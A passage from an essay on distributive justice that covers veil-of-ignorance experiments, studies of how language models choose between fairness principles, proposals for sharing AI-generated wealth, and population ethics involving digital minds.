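- maximize the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes to an amount the group specified.

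The students could also propose their own rules. In the basic version, they first passed a test on the four principles, then practised by choosing one in each of four problems. After each choice, they drew their income class from a bag and earned $1 for every $10,000 of income. Then they discussed the principles and voted by secret ballot. If they agreed unanimously, their principle determined which distributions could set their pay, and each student got a random place in one of them. If they did not agree unanimously, the experimenters drew from all the distributions.

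One practice problem offered four distributions, each with five income classes. The averages in the last column assume that the classes are equally large.

| Distribution | Low | Medium low | Medium | Medium high | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $12,000 | $13,000 | $24,000 | $27,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| Second | $13,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
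| Third | $14,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 | $24,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| Fourth | $15,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

Maximizing the average selects the first distribution, and maximizing the lowest income selects the fourth. A floor of $14,000 selects the third. The third distribution's lowest income is $2,000 higher than the first's, and its average is only $400 lower. Moving from the third to the fourth would raise the lowest income by another $1,000 but lower the average by $3,000.

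Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78 percent chose a floor constraint. Ten chose to maximize the average income, and only one chose to maximize the lowest. Seven groups in Poland failed to agree, but the experimenters there had ended the discussion after five minutes. Every other group that needed a unanimous vote reached one.

Some students reasoned much like Frankfurt. One wanted everybody to have "the basic things" and added, "After that I don't really care." Others worried that a high floor would leave people little reason to work, or that a cap would stop them from getting rich. A floor without a cap addressed most of these concerns.

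The result is strong evidence against maximin as a prediction of what people choose. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also treat it as evidence against Harsanyi, which is less convincing because he was writing about utility, not income. In the practice problem, the third distribution has the highest average utility if each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. A student who accepted Harsanyi's reasoning might therefore vote for a floor on income.

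For the same reason, the vote doesn't show that people prefer sufficiency to priority. A moderate priority curve wasn't on the list, and it would often lead to the same distribution as a floor. Students could add principles, but few people would think to propose a curve. To separate the two views, an experiment could let people choose a floor and then offer them distributions that all satisfy it. For instance, they might choose between 199 years of life for everyone and Holtug's unequal lifespans of 100 and 300 years. Someone who cares only about the floor would have no reason to give up the higher average of the unequal lifespans.

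The groups agreed much less about the level of the floor. The average was $11,272 in Florida, $10,269 in Manitoba and $10,983 in Maryland, close to the $10,000 poverty line the experimenters used for comparison. In Poland it was $19,733, nearly twice as high as in the other three places.

Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2018 study by J. P. Bruner as further evidence for combining a floor with maximization. But what people choose behind the veil also depends on the problem they are given, and they don't always protect the worst off. In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman published "Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good".

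Studies of need suggest that a single threshold may be too simple. In work by Alexander Max Bauer and colleagues, summarized on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, impartial observers and decision-makers ranked survival first among people's needs, followed by decency, belonging and autonomy. This ranking fits a view with several thresholds better than one that treats every shortfall alike. It also suggests that many people would resist a sufficiency view that made autonomy the main test of having enough.

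### What language models choose

Because a language model has no class, race or childhood of its own to set aside, *Justice After Identity* asks whether its judgements could approximate an impartial "view from everywhere", built from the many human perspectives in its training data. The paper also warns that the data overrepresent educated, English-speaking and well-connected people, and that later training may teach a model to sound fair without following any theory of justice.

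Researchers could invent groups with unfamiliar names, give each an income, a level of health and a population, and test whether a model's choice changes when familiar racial or religious labels replace the invented names. They could also compare the model's answers when it is told it has an equal chance of being anyone, as Harsanyi assumed, with its answers when it is given no probabilities, as Rawls proposed. If the answers match, the model isn't responding to this difference between Harsanyi and Rawls.

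Existing studies don't find one rule that all models follow. In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, Dong, Ma and colleagues asked four open models questions about income distribution, social mobility and migration, based on the veil of ignorance. Some, such as phi4, leaned toward equality, while others, such as gemma3, favoured utilitarian or riskier outcomes.

Models also seem to choose different rules in different tasks. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on decisions about care for rare diseases. All selected justice more often than the other three principles of medical ethics, and they mostly treated justice as equal distribution rather than distribution by need. Equal shares can be a poor way to help the worst off, because a severely ill patient may need far more than an equal share to have enough.

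By contrast, the models that Shi and colleagues tested mostly favoured output when assigning tasks, and random assignment spread the tasks more evenly than any of them did. Their choices were also easy to shift. Limiting the length of their answers made them favour output more strongly, while threats or temptations in the prompt made them spread the tasks more evenly.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that models' allocations didn't match people's preferences and failed to use money to reduce inequality. The form of the question also mattered, as some models behaved very differently when they could select an allocation from a list instead of producing one. Models may also be less generous than people when they have a share of their own. Han and colleagues report that models almost never accepted a swap that left them worse off but helped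 someone else, though people sometimes did.

These results are a reason not to treat a model's unprompted choice as the considered judgment of everyone whose writing it learned from. They also suggest stating the intended principle explicitly. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) found that models followed a particular fairness criterion best when the prompt stated it as a mathematical objective and left out the word "fairness". When the prompt included that word, models mixed the criterion with their own prior notions of fairness. Telling a model to guarantee everyone at least 25 units and then maximize the total should therefore work better than telling it to be fair to the worst off.

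### What these choices can justify

A widely chosen rule may be legitimate, in the sense that people have good reason to accept it as their common rule, without being correct. People who think another rule is better can still accept the result of a fair procedure, as the losers of an election do.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think experiments can help discover what is fair, as well as provide legitimacy, if the participants reason impartially. To check for impartiality, they tested whether students' backgrounds explained their groups' choices. Polish and North American students differed in age, ambitions and attitudes, but 9 of 12 Polish groups and all 14 North American groups chose a floor under similar conditions. Background didn't predict the choice of principle. This is reassuring, but so few groups chose anything else that there was little variation for background to explain.

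Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. In *Biases in choices about fairness*, Michaelson (2015) varied how many people gained or lost from a distribution and how large the gains were. The study found evidence that several biases known from risky choices, including those behind prospect theory, also affect choices about fairness. If most people share a bias, they will still have it behind a veil that hides their own interests, and neither a large sample nor a unanimous vote will remove it.

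The experiments also left out many of the hardest cases. Participants could end up with a sparse field or a low income, but not with an incurable disease whose treatment would use up everyone else's surplus. So a student who votes for a floor of $11,000 hasn't necessarily accepted the sacrifices that Widerquist thinks absolute priority would require.

The case for legitimacy is stronger, though it depends on who takes part. Weidinger and colleagues recruited British residents, who can't consent on behalf of everyone an AI system will affect, and neither can a model. *Justice After Identity* argues that a government doesn't meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say, and that the people affected must be able to correct how a system represents them. An experiment can identify a promising proposal for those people to debate, and a floor combined with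 the highest average is a better candidate than maximin.

Even real consent wouldn't settle whether a principle is correct. If the four people in the example agreed on plan B from behind a veil, the fourth person couldn't later complain that the others had rigged the choice. But the first person would have 16 units, and if a decent life takes 25, that would still be too little even though they had voted for the plan.

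## Abundance and plans for sharing AI income

Plan C guarantees everyone 25 units of well-being, but its total is half of plan A's. If AI made the economy many times larger, a generous guarantee might cost so little that supporters of all three views could accept it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, make this argument about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. They assume it could arrive this century and ask which policies would then become more attractive, whatever values we start with.

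### The cost of $40,000 each

In their illustration, 5 percent of world output is enough to give everyone a basic income (a regular payment without conditions) of $40,000 a year, plus excellent health care and other services. The income alone would cost $328 trillion a year for about 8.2 billion people. For that to be 5 percent of output, the world would have to produce about $6,600 trillion a year.

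World output is now roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates, so it would have to grow about 55-fold, or a little under six doublings. Providing the same income today would cost nearly three times world output. Spending 5 percent of today's output on equal payments would give each person about $730 a year, or $2 a day.

How soon a $40,000 guarantee becomes affordable depends on growth. At 3 percent a year it would take about 135 years, and at 30 percent about 15. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson's argument that output could double every year, or even every month, once machines match human intelligence. Their illustration shows how cheap the guarantee would be in a much larger economy, but gives no reason to expect that economy by a particular date.

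They think the case for a basic income would be stronger in such an economy because it would pay people more, take a smaller share of output and do less damage by discouraging work. The worry that it discourages work, which some of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students shared, matters much less if machines do most of the work. Dario Amodei similarly observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that debates about inequality usually assume growth is fragile, and he suspects that powerful AI will overturn that assumption.

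Even the total view favours the guarantee more strongly as the economy grows. If every doubling of income again adds the same amount to well-being, an extra $730 today for someone living on $1,000 a year would outweigh a 5 percent income loss for about 11 other people. In the larger economy, an extra $40,000 for the same person would outweigh that loss for about 72 people.

### A small share for certain

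Bostrom and colleagues call their proposal "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. If a tiny share of resources can satisfy a value, and hardly anyone objects except because of the cost, that value should get that share. The aim is to make sure the share isn't zero. Suppose 0.1 percent of a rich state's output could give everyone in the world an excellent life. A guaranteed gift of 0.1 percent would then be better for the world's poor than a 90 percent chance of a gift of 10 percent, although the expected gift would be 90 times smaller.

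They offer several reasons to accept this. Many people with a stake in the outcome would prefer it. Someone unsure which moral view is right can give each view something while giving up little. Anyone who wants to be even slightly generous should make sure they will act generously.

But a low cost doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. Giving each of them $730 a year would cost about 0.4 percent of world output. Yet in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. Part of the difficulty is getting money to people, but this record is a reason to rely on binding commitments rather than future generosity.

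### Shared risk and uncertain winners

Bostrom and colleagues give two reasons to make such a commitment that don't depend on generosity. One is that superintelligence could kill everyone, including people who had no part in building it. They imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but shares this risk. They argue that fairness requires that she also share in the benefits if things go well, since nobody could compensate her if they went badly.

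This is a good argument for including everyone, but it doesn't favour the worst off, because a millionaire who faces the same risk has the same claim. It also doesn't establish how large the payment should be or whether imposing the risk is acceptable.

Their other reason is that nobody knows who will build superintelligence. Most people would gain less from a second fortune than from a first, so they have reason to insure themselves by agreeing in advance to share. The psychologist Joshua Greene, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, similarly recommends committing "before we know who really has it".

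A two-country example shows how far self-interest supports sharing. Each country produces 1 unit, but whichever builds superintelligence first will produce 100. Under a possible pact, the winner gives the loser 10 units, leaving them with 90 and 11. We can measure each country's prospects by the average number of times its output doubles.

| Chance of winning | No pact | Winner gives 10 units | Equal split |
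|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 90 percent | 6.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| 99 percent | 6.6 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

A country with a 90 percent chance of winning would sign the pact but refuse an equal split. Above about 96 percent, it would do better to refuse the pact too. Self-interest therefore supports a modest guaranteed share if the countries agree to it early. It gives no reason to share with a country that has no chance of winning, because that country has nothing to offer in return, so only the argument from shared risk covers the girl in Azerbaijan.

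### Where the three views still disagree

Average output per person would be $800,000, so guaranteeing everyone a $40,000 income would leave 95 percent of output. If each doubling of income still counts equally, the gap between $40,000 and $800,000 is as large as the gap between $2,000 and $40,000, because both are twentyfold. Narrowing the first gap would be better on the priority view, and also on the total view if that didn't reduce output too much. On a pure sufficiency view on which $40,000 is enough, narrowing it wouldn't matter.

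The three views converge only if well-being almost stops rising as income grows. Suppose it approaches a ceiling of 100, and an income of $2,000 gets a person halfway there. One curve with this shape gives about 95 units at $40,000 and 99.8 at $800,000, so the distribution of income above $40,000 would matter little. The benefits of vaccines and basic nutrition level off like this, since a vaccinated person gains nothing from a second identical course, but the benefits of money as a whole may not. Diminishing returns support a floor under all three views, but they don't make the distribution above it unimportant.

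Growth also can't make everything plentiful. AI may make houses cheap to build, but it can't add land around a bay. A person with the average income who spent 5 percent of it on land would spend $40,000, as much as the entire guarantee. People who had only the guarantee might be able to afford excellent food and medicine but not a home anywhere near their families. A guarantee of enough housing would then have to provide the housing itself or rise with rents.

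Status, by contrast, is scarce because it depends on rank, and no one's rank changes if everyone's income doubles. Although a society can guarantee everyone respect, it can't give everyone a high rank.

Political power is the most important scarce good because it can determine whether the other guarantees last. Bostrom and colleagues point out that most people would prefer certain control over their own life to a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives, so they recommend guaranteeing each person some power. They also warn that automated surveillance and security could let a government survive without public support. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, add that governments currently depend on citizens' work and taxes. People who live on payments from a state that no longer depends on their work or taxes have little power to object if it cuts those payments.

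Some aims can always use more resources. Two rival states that each want the larger army will regret every dollar they give away, however rich they become. The total view can have the same problem if it counts lives that don't yet exist, including those of digital minds, because more resources might always support more lives. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable universe could support roughly 10^35 human lives. For a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible, giving up 5 percent of resources could mean losing 5 percent of those lives.

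### Before the abundance arrives

While output is still limited, money spent on a guarantee can't be invested in growth. Suppose output doubles every year for six years, and we can either give $730 now to someone living on $1,000 a year or invest it so that it grows with the economy. After six years the investment would be worth about $46,700, and the person would already have an income of $41,000. Giving them the money then would more than double their income for that year, whereas giving them $730 now would raise this year's income by 73%. On the total view, investing is narrowly better, even though the person will be much richer by then.

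That result depends on the later payment reaching the person. The person might die first, or the owners of the investment might refuse to share. If the chance that the payment will arrive is below about 72 percent, the total view favours paying now. A priority view that considers how badly off people are now, as well as over their whole lives, gives a further reason not to wait.

Huang and Manning think there is a serious danger that those who control AI will refuse to share its benefits. By the time everyone agrees that redistribution is necessary, they may be powerful enough to avoid paying for it. Huang and Manning therefore recommend "predistribution", which means giving people education, capital and access to AI before wealth becomes concentrated. Their model is Rawls's property-owning democracy, in which ownership is widespread and the state does more than top up incomes. One precedent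 they cite is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans.

Predistribution addresses the worry about power better than a promise of later payments, but it is a poor guarantee of income. A share in an AI company can lose its value, and someone who is hungry may have to sell it. People therefore also need an income floor in the early years. The floor shouldn't have absolute priority over growth, because slowing growth would delay a far better floor for billions of people. A heavily weighted floor, like Freiman's version of sufficiency, can account for both immediate need and growth.

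People who lose their jobs to AI may not be the worst off in this period. An American whose income falls from $80,000 to $25,000 a year has lost a lot, but still has 25 times the income of someone living on $1,000. All three views can support paying the poorer person first. A programme that replaces lost wages follows a different principle, which is to protect what people already had.

### What the main plans would do

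Most plans for sharing AI income don't mention the three views, but we can compare the plans by who pays, when, and to whom. Dennis and colleagues group international plans into those that share money, access to AI systems, or the resources for building them, such as computing power. Other proposals come from Sen. Bernie Sanders, Amodei, OpenAI, and Anthropic.

| Plan | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who receives | Rule |
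|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign it | Profits above a very high level | Left open, potentially people worldwide | None until someone decides how to distribute the money |
| Larger foreign aid | Governments that tax AI profits | Yearly budgets | Poorer countries | Favours the worse off |
| Global AI fund | AI companies and leading AI states | Agreed contributions | Development projects in poorer countries | Favours the worse off and aims at growth |
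| Sanders's wealth fund | The largest American AI companies, in shares | $200 million in annual sales | Everyone in the United States | Equal shares, with a floor later |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Not settled | Returns on the fund's investments | Every citizen | A share in growth |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | Government, possibly with AI company shares | None, since they should start now | Eventually every American, with early priority for those most exposed to AI | A share in growth |
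| Anthropic's income floor | Government | Unemployment above historical peaks | People without enough work | A floor |
| Basic income, as Amodei describes it | AI companies or people with capital gains | A large, permanent fall in demand for labour | Everyone | A floor, if the payment is large enough |
| Shared computing power | Governments, donors or cloud companies | A successful application | Mostly developers in poorer countries | Growth and technological independence |

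Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2019. As Dennis and colleagues describe it, a company promises in advance to donate a meaningful part of its profits if they exceed a set level, possibly a noticeable fraction of world output. The promise has a low expected cost while such profits are unlikely, and it may improve the company's reputation. Keeping it would be expensive, so it may need to be legally binding from the start.

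The clause's threshold applies to the company, not to the people it helps. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent of world output, and the company gives away half of everything it earns above that. A company that earned $2 trillion today would owe $400 billion, or about $49 for each person in the world. If world output reached $6,600 trillion and one company earned a tenth of it, the clause would provide about $36,000 each. The clause therefore costs the company little unless there is abundance, but for the same reason it offers people almost no protection during the transition.

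How the money is divided matters as much as the amount. Dennis and colleagues ask whether states should get equal shares, whether shares should depend on population, and whether the least developed states should get more, but they leave these questions open. If 195 countries split $350 billion equally, a country with 10,000 people would get about $180,000 per person, and a country with 1.4 billion would get about $1.30 per person. Equal payments to individuals would avoid this disparity. A prioritarian would pay poor people more.

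A basic income comes closest to the guarantee in Bostrom and colleagues' illustration. However, $40,000 may not be enough for someone who needs expensive care, which is presumably why the illustration also includes health care. For the same total cost, a government could pay less to people who already have plenty and more to people with greater needs, but it would then have to check everyone's circumstances, which a basic income avoids.

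Wealth funds give people a share of the wealth, not a guaranteed minimum. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* cites the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has over $89 billion in assets and paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's fund would initially pay each person about the same amount. It would have to become about forty times as large for its 5 percent dividend to pay each person $40,000. If AI companies lost value, the payment would shrink, regardless of how much people needed it.

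Dennis and colleagues see an advantage in tying a fund to the value of AI companies, because the fund should then grow when AI causes the most disruption. They describe an international version of an "AI Growth Bond", in which a public body buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends. This works as insurance if the companies' profits rise as jobs disappear. But competition could make AI so cheap that many people lose their jobs while AI companies earn little. A general tax would protect people better in that case, because the businesses and consumers who gained from cheap AI would pay it.

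Money often helps the worst off more directly than access to AI does. In January 2025, a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, so lower prices there would help. But Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and that only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Cheaper subscriptions would mainly benefit people who already have a computer or smartphone, whereas people who get cash can spend it on AI or on other things, such as food.

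Computing power serves most people's needs less directly. Governments could pool it, as European countries pool equipment for particle physics at CERN, or subsidize it for particular developers. This could help a poor country build AI suited to its own languages, farms and hospitals, and depend less on foreign companies. It could also help someone build weapons, or intensify a race in which developers neglect safety. Those risks matter on both the total view and the priority view, and the people with the least protection may suffer most from them.

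Countries can gain power by sharing the benefits of AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that international schemes currently tend to strengthen the United States and China. They compare this with global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products. They suggest that a country such as India, with its huge market for AI, might be able to bargain for better terms. If a foreign government can withdraw a benefit at will, the recipients may have enough now but no assurance that they will keep it.

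### Positions in late 2026

AI companies now discuss redistribution openly but have promised few specific payments. In June, Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* for the United States that ties policies to the unemployment rate. When unemployment is about 5 percent, the framework recommends capital accounts, wage insurance and training. At about 10 percent, it adds longer unemployment insurance and monthly payments for people who have exhausted their benefits. If unemployment exceeds historical peaks, the framework would gradually replace payments based on previous wages with a common minimum.

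The framework starts by protecting people's existing positions and moves toward sufficiency as disruption grows. Anthropic argues that replacing wages becomes hard to justify once people have been out of work for years. Unemployment is an imperfect trigger because people can keep their jobs while their pay falls, so Anthropic also recommends watching wages and labour's share of income. For the most severe case, it lists basic income and AI wealth funds as possibilities but writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". It says it will pay its "fair share" but names no figure. According to Fortune (2026), it has committed an initial $200 million to a fund for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Anthropic says the fund's priorities include ways to give workers a stake in growth before disruption arrives.

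OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its proposals "early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000. OpenAI's plan for a public wealth fund, quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, leaves its financing open. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately suggested that large companies give such a fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year. If the fund kept all the shares, it would take about 27 years to own half of each company, which Sanders's bill would achieve at once.

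That bill would also give the public some control through a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The commission could use the fund's votes to block decisions that harm the public. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first.

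President Trump has also shown interest in public ownership. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reported in early June that he planned to discuss it with AI companies, though no legal mechanism for it existed. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reported that he was still exploring a government stake later that month. In August, the British member of Parliament Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund. Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*, presents the fund as a way to build data centres and share the wealth they create, but it isn't government policy.

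Shared ownership could also protect AI companies. Zuckerman (2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. A government that depends on AI dividends has a reason to avoid rules that would reduce them, even when those rules would protect the people who receive the money.

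The American and British funds are national plans. Anthropic's detailed recommendations apply only to the United States, although the company describes their principles as global. If the first yearly dividend from Sanders's fund were divided among everyone who shares the risks of AI, each person would get about $43.

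## When recipients differ in kind and number

In the cases so far, every recipient has been a human being, and every choice has affected a fixed group. Neither condition will hold if some AI systems turn out to have lives that can go well or badly. Such systems might benefit far more from a given resource than people do, and somebody would have to decide how many to create.

### The utility monster

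Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a utility monster, a being that always gains much more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. The total view seems to require us to give it everything. Parfit replied that the example has less force because we can't imagine, even dimly, a life so much better than any human life.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that AI could make something like the monster real. They assume that suitably designed software could be conscious and that its interests could matter as much as ours. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and describe several ways a digital mind could become one.

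Anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does in centuries. Competition might then push wages down to what a digital mind needs to keep running, which could be too little to keep a human alive. Each copy may also need little energy. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life when used for digital minds.

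A digital mind that already exists could benefit from running faster. Computer clock speeds are millions of times higher than the firing rates of neurons, so a humanlike digital mind might think thousands of times faster than we do. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if it lived through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, we should count that as a thousand years of life. People usually gain less and less from extra money, but until hardware neared its limits, doubling this mind's budget would nearly double the amount of life it got.

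Greater capacity for well-being is more speculative. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much, so evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Boredom and tolerance also weaken pleasures. Engineers could design digital minds without these limits. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, they could even build a mind whose only wish is already satisfied, such as the wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Many people will doubt that such a mind has a good life, but the advantages of copying and low running costs don't depend on any particular theory of well-being.

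### Dividing 110 units

Suppose we have 110 units of resources to divide. Each unit gives a human one unit of well-being and a digital mind ten, however much they already have. The table shows the resulting well-being when one human shares with one digital mind, and then the human's well-being when there are 40 digital minds. Crisp's rule uses the square root and a threshold of 25.

| Rule | Human, with one digital mind | The one digital mind | Human, with 40 digital minds |
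|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0 | 1,100 | 0 |
| Priority view, γ = 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| Priority view, γ = 1 | 55 | 550 | 2.7 |
| Priority view, γ = 2 | 83.6 | 264 | 8.1 |
| Leximin | 100 | 100 | 22 |
| Crisp's rule | 25 | 850 | 10 |

Under the total view, the human gets nothing. This result would be less harsh if each of the human's first few units of resources brought more than ten units of well-being, as food might for someone who is starving.

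Under the priority view, the split depends on the curve. At γ = 1, the human and the digital mind get equal shares, because the digital mind gains ten times as much from each unit but is also ten times as well off. With a steeper curve, the human gets more than half.

Crisp's rule brings both recipients to 25 and gives everything left over to the digital mind. A digital mind needs only 2.5 units of resources to reach 25, so there is enough for the human and up to 34 digital minds. With 40 digital minds, someone must fall short. The rule then brings all 40 to 25 and leaves the human at 10, because moving resources to the human would take away ten times as much well-being as the human gained. The head-count rule would also leave the human short, because 40 recipients then have enough, compared with 35 if the human is one of them. Humans are therefore guaranteed enough only if there are few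 enough digital minds, or if we reserve part of the resources for humans.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating a single being that outweighs a human with many beings that do so collectively. The distinction makes no difference on the total view, but it matters on the priority view, which protects well against one utility monster but poorly against many. At γ = 2, a single digital mind gets less than a quarter of the resources, while 40 of them together get about 93 percent.

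Shulman and Bostrom warn that if every digital mind received an equal basic income, copying could soon push the payment below what a human needs to survive. Adjusting payments to give everyone equal benefits wouldn't help, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

### Terms for living together

Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise that gives digital super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent. On the total view, this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They think it could also be more than 90 percent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich.

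The compromise depends heavily on that wealth. In the example, 0.01 percent of the resources would give the human 0.011 units, and the stock would have to grow to 250,000 units for that share to provide 25. On the priority view, whether the share is fair depends on the number of digital minds. At γ = 1, it is right if there are 9,999 digital minds for each human, and far too small if there are only a few.

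Humans would also need some assurance that a much larger and more capable population would keep the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying and voting, and propose asking whether we would accept the same limits for people. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, we would probably set quotas or require parents to post a bond for each child's support. If people could duplicate themselves, we might make them share their vote with their copies. This test guards against simple prejudice. It also fits two principles Shulman and Bostrom endorse, which together imply that beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came to exist.

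Another suggestion is to design most digital minds to want to protect humans. We would object to parents who engineered a child's loyalties before birth, but Shulman and Bostrom reply that a digital mind has no natural default preferences, so programmers must give it some. That is true, but it doesn't justify choosing the preferences that most benefit those who choose them. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman add that current human norms won't always be appropriate for minds so different from ours.

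Limits on copying are easier to defend than unequal shares, because they take nothing from a mind that already exists. On a strict person-affecting view, we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create happy people. However, this view also implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. If additional good lives make the world better, limiting copying gives up some of that value, and we need a way to measure how much.

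### How many lives

Parfit showed that the total view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose a life at zero units is neither good nor bad for the person living it. One hundred people at 100 units each have a total of 10,000, so on the total view, more than 10,000 people at 1 unit each would be better.

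The priority view makes this worse. With the square root as g, the hundred people score 1,000 and each person at 1 unit scores 1. So the view ranks just over 1,000 people at 1 unit above the original hundred, even though they have only about a tenth of the total well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Super-repugnant Conclusion. It happens because most of the larger population's well-being comes at low levels, where the priority view gives it more weight. Some steeper curves don't work at all here. At γ = 2, every life with positive well-being has a negative score, so adding any happy person would count as a loss.

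Parfit proposed using the priority view only when the same people exist in every outcome, so his proposal doesn't settle how many digital minds to run. A defender of the total view can point out that other theories have problems similar to its own. Spears and Stefánsson (2021, *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*) examine a family of views designed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. They find that, under plausible assumptions about the world's population, these views still have implications that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejects the total view because it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

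If the threshold is well above zero, the head-count rule doesn't favor creating many lives barely worth living, but it has a similar fault. It ranks 101 people with exactly 25 units each above 100 people with 1,000 each, because one more person has enough. It also favors creating recipients who need few resources to reach the threshold. With 110 units of resources, we could bring either four humans or 44 digital minds to the threshold, and the rule ranks the second option higher.

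### Critical levels

A critical level is the level of well-being at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) gives the standard formula, in which c is the critical level:

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c).

At c = 0, this is the total view. At c = 25, each life at 1 unit lowers the score by 24, so no number of such lives can outweigh the hundred people at 100.

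However, adding people whose lives are good but below 25 now lowers an outcome's score. Adding one person at −50 lowers it by 75, while adding four people at 5 lowers it by 80. The formula therefore prefers adding one miserable person to adding four people whose lives are worth living, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. It also ranks more than 7,500 people at 26 above the hundred at 100. We could raise the critical level until lives just above it seemed good enough, but then more good lives would count as losses. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) calls a high critical level a "double-edged sword".

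In *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021) combine a critical level with a threshold. Like Crisp's rule, their ranking compares weighted shortfalls first. If those are equal, it compares the sum of g(w) − g(c) over everyone at or above the threshold. When the population is fixed and there are enough resources for everyone to reach the threshold, this amounts to a floor constraint. Unlike a floor constraint, it also ranks outcomes in which someone must fall short.

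The critical level can't be below the threshold. If 25 were enough but the critical level were 10, adding someone at 15 to a person at 20 would be an improvement. Under absolute priority, an improvement below the threshold outweighs anything above it, so (20, 15, 30) would be better than (20, 40, 30). But the second person is worse off in the first outcome, and nobody is better off.

Bossert and colleagues prove that their ranking avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions only if the threshold is exactly zero and the critical level is above it. With a threshold of 25, a person at 20 falls short, so adding enough such people ranks as worse than adding one person in misery. A threshold of zero avoids this, but it guarantees people only a life that isn't bad for them. Most sufficientarians want to guarantee much more, so the result helps them less than it first appears.

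### One very good life

Critical levels also bring back the utility monster. Suppose we can use the 110 units to create as many digital minds as we like. With a critical level of 25, creating 44 minds at 25 scores 0, while creating one mind at 1,100 scores 1,075. In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa uses the title phrase for the claim that for any population, some population of just one individual would be better. Both the total view and the view that ranks populations by average well-being imply this claim. Nozick's original case involved harm and inequality, but this one involves neither, because nobody loses anything and the population has only one member.

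Stroppa proposes a priority curve with an upper limit. One such curve is g(w) = w / (w + 25), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Two people at 25 score 0.5 each, so together they outweigh any single life, however good. The drawback is a form of absolute priority without a threshold, since raising someone from 25 to 30 outweighs any possible gain to a person who already has 1,000. Without a critical level, 26 lives at 1 unit would also be better than any single life.

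Combining the two ideas works better. If each mind counts for g(w) − g(25), the best use of the 110 units is to create 18 digital minds with about 61 units each. This avoids both extremes, though people whose lives are good but below 25 still count against an outcome.

### Separate settings for inequality and population

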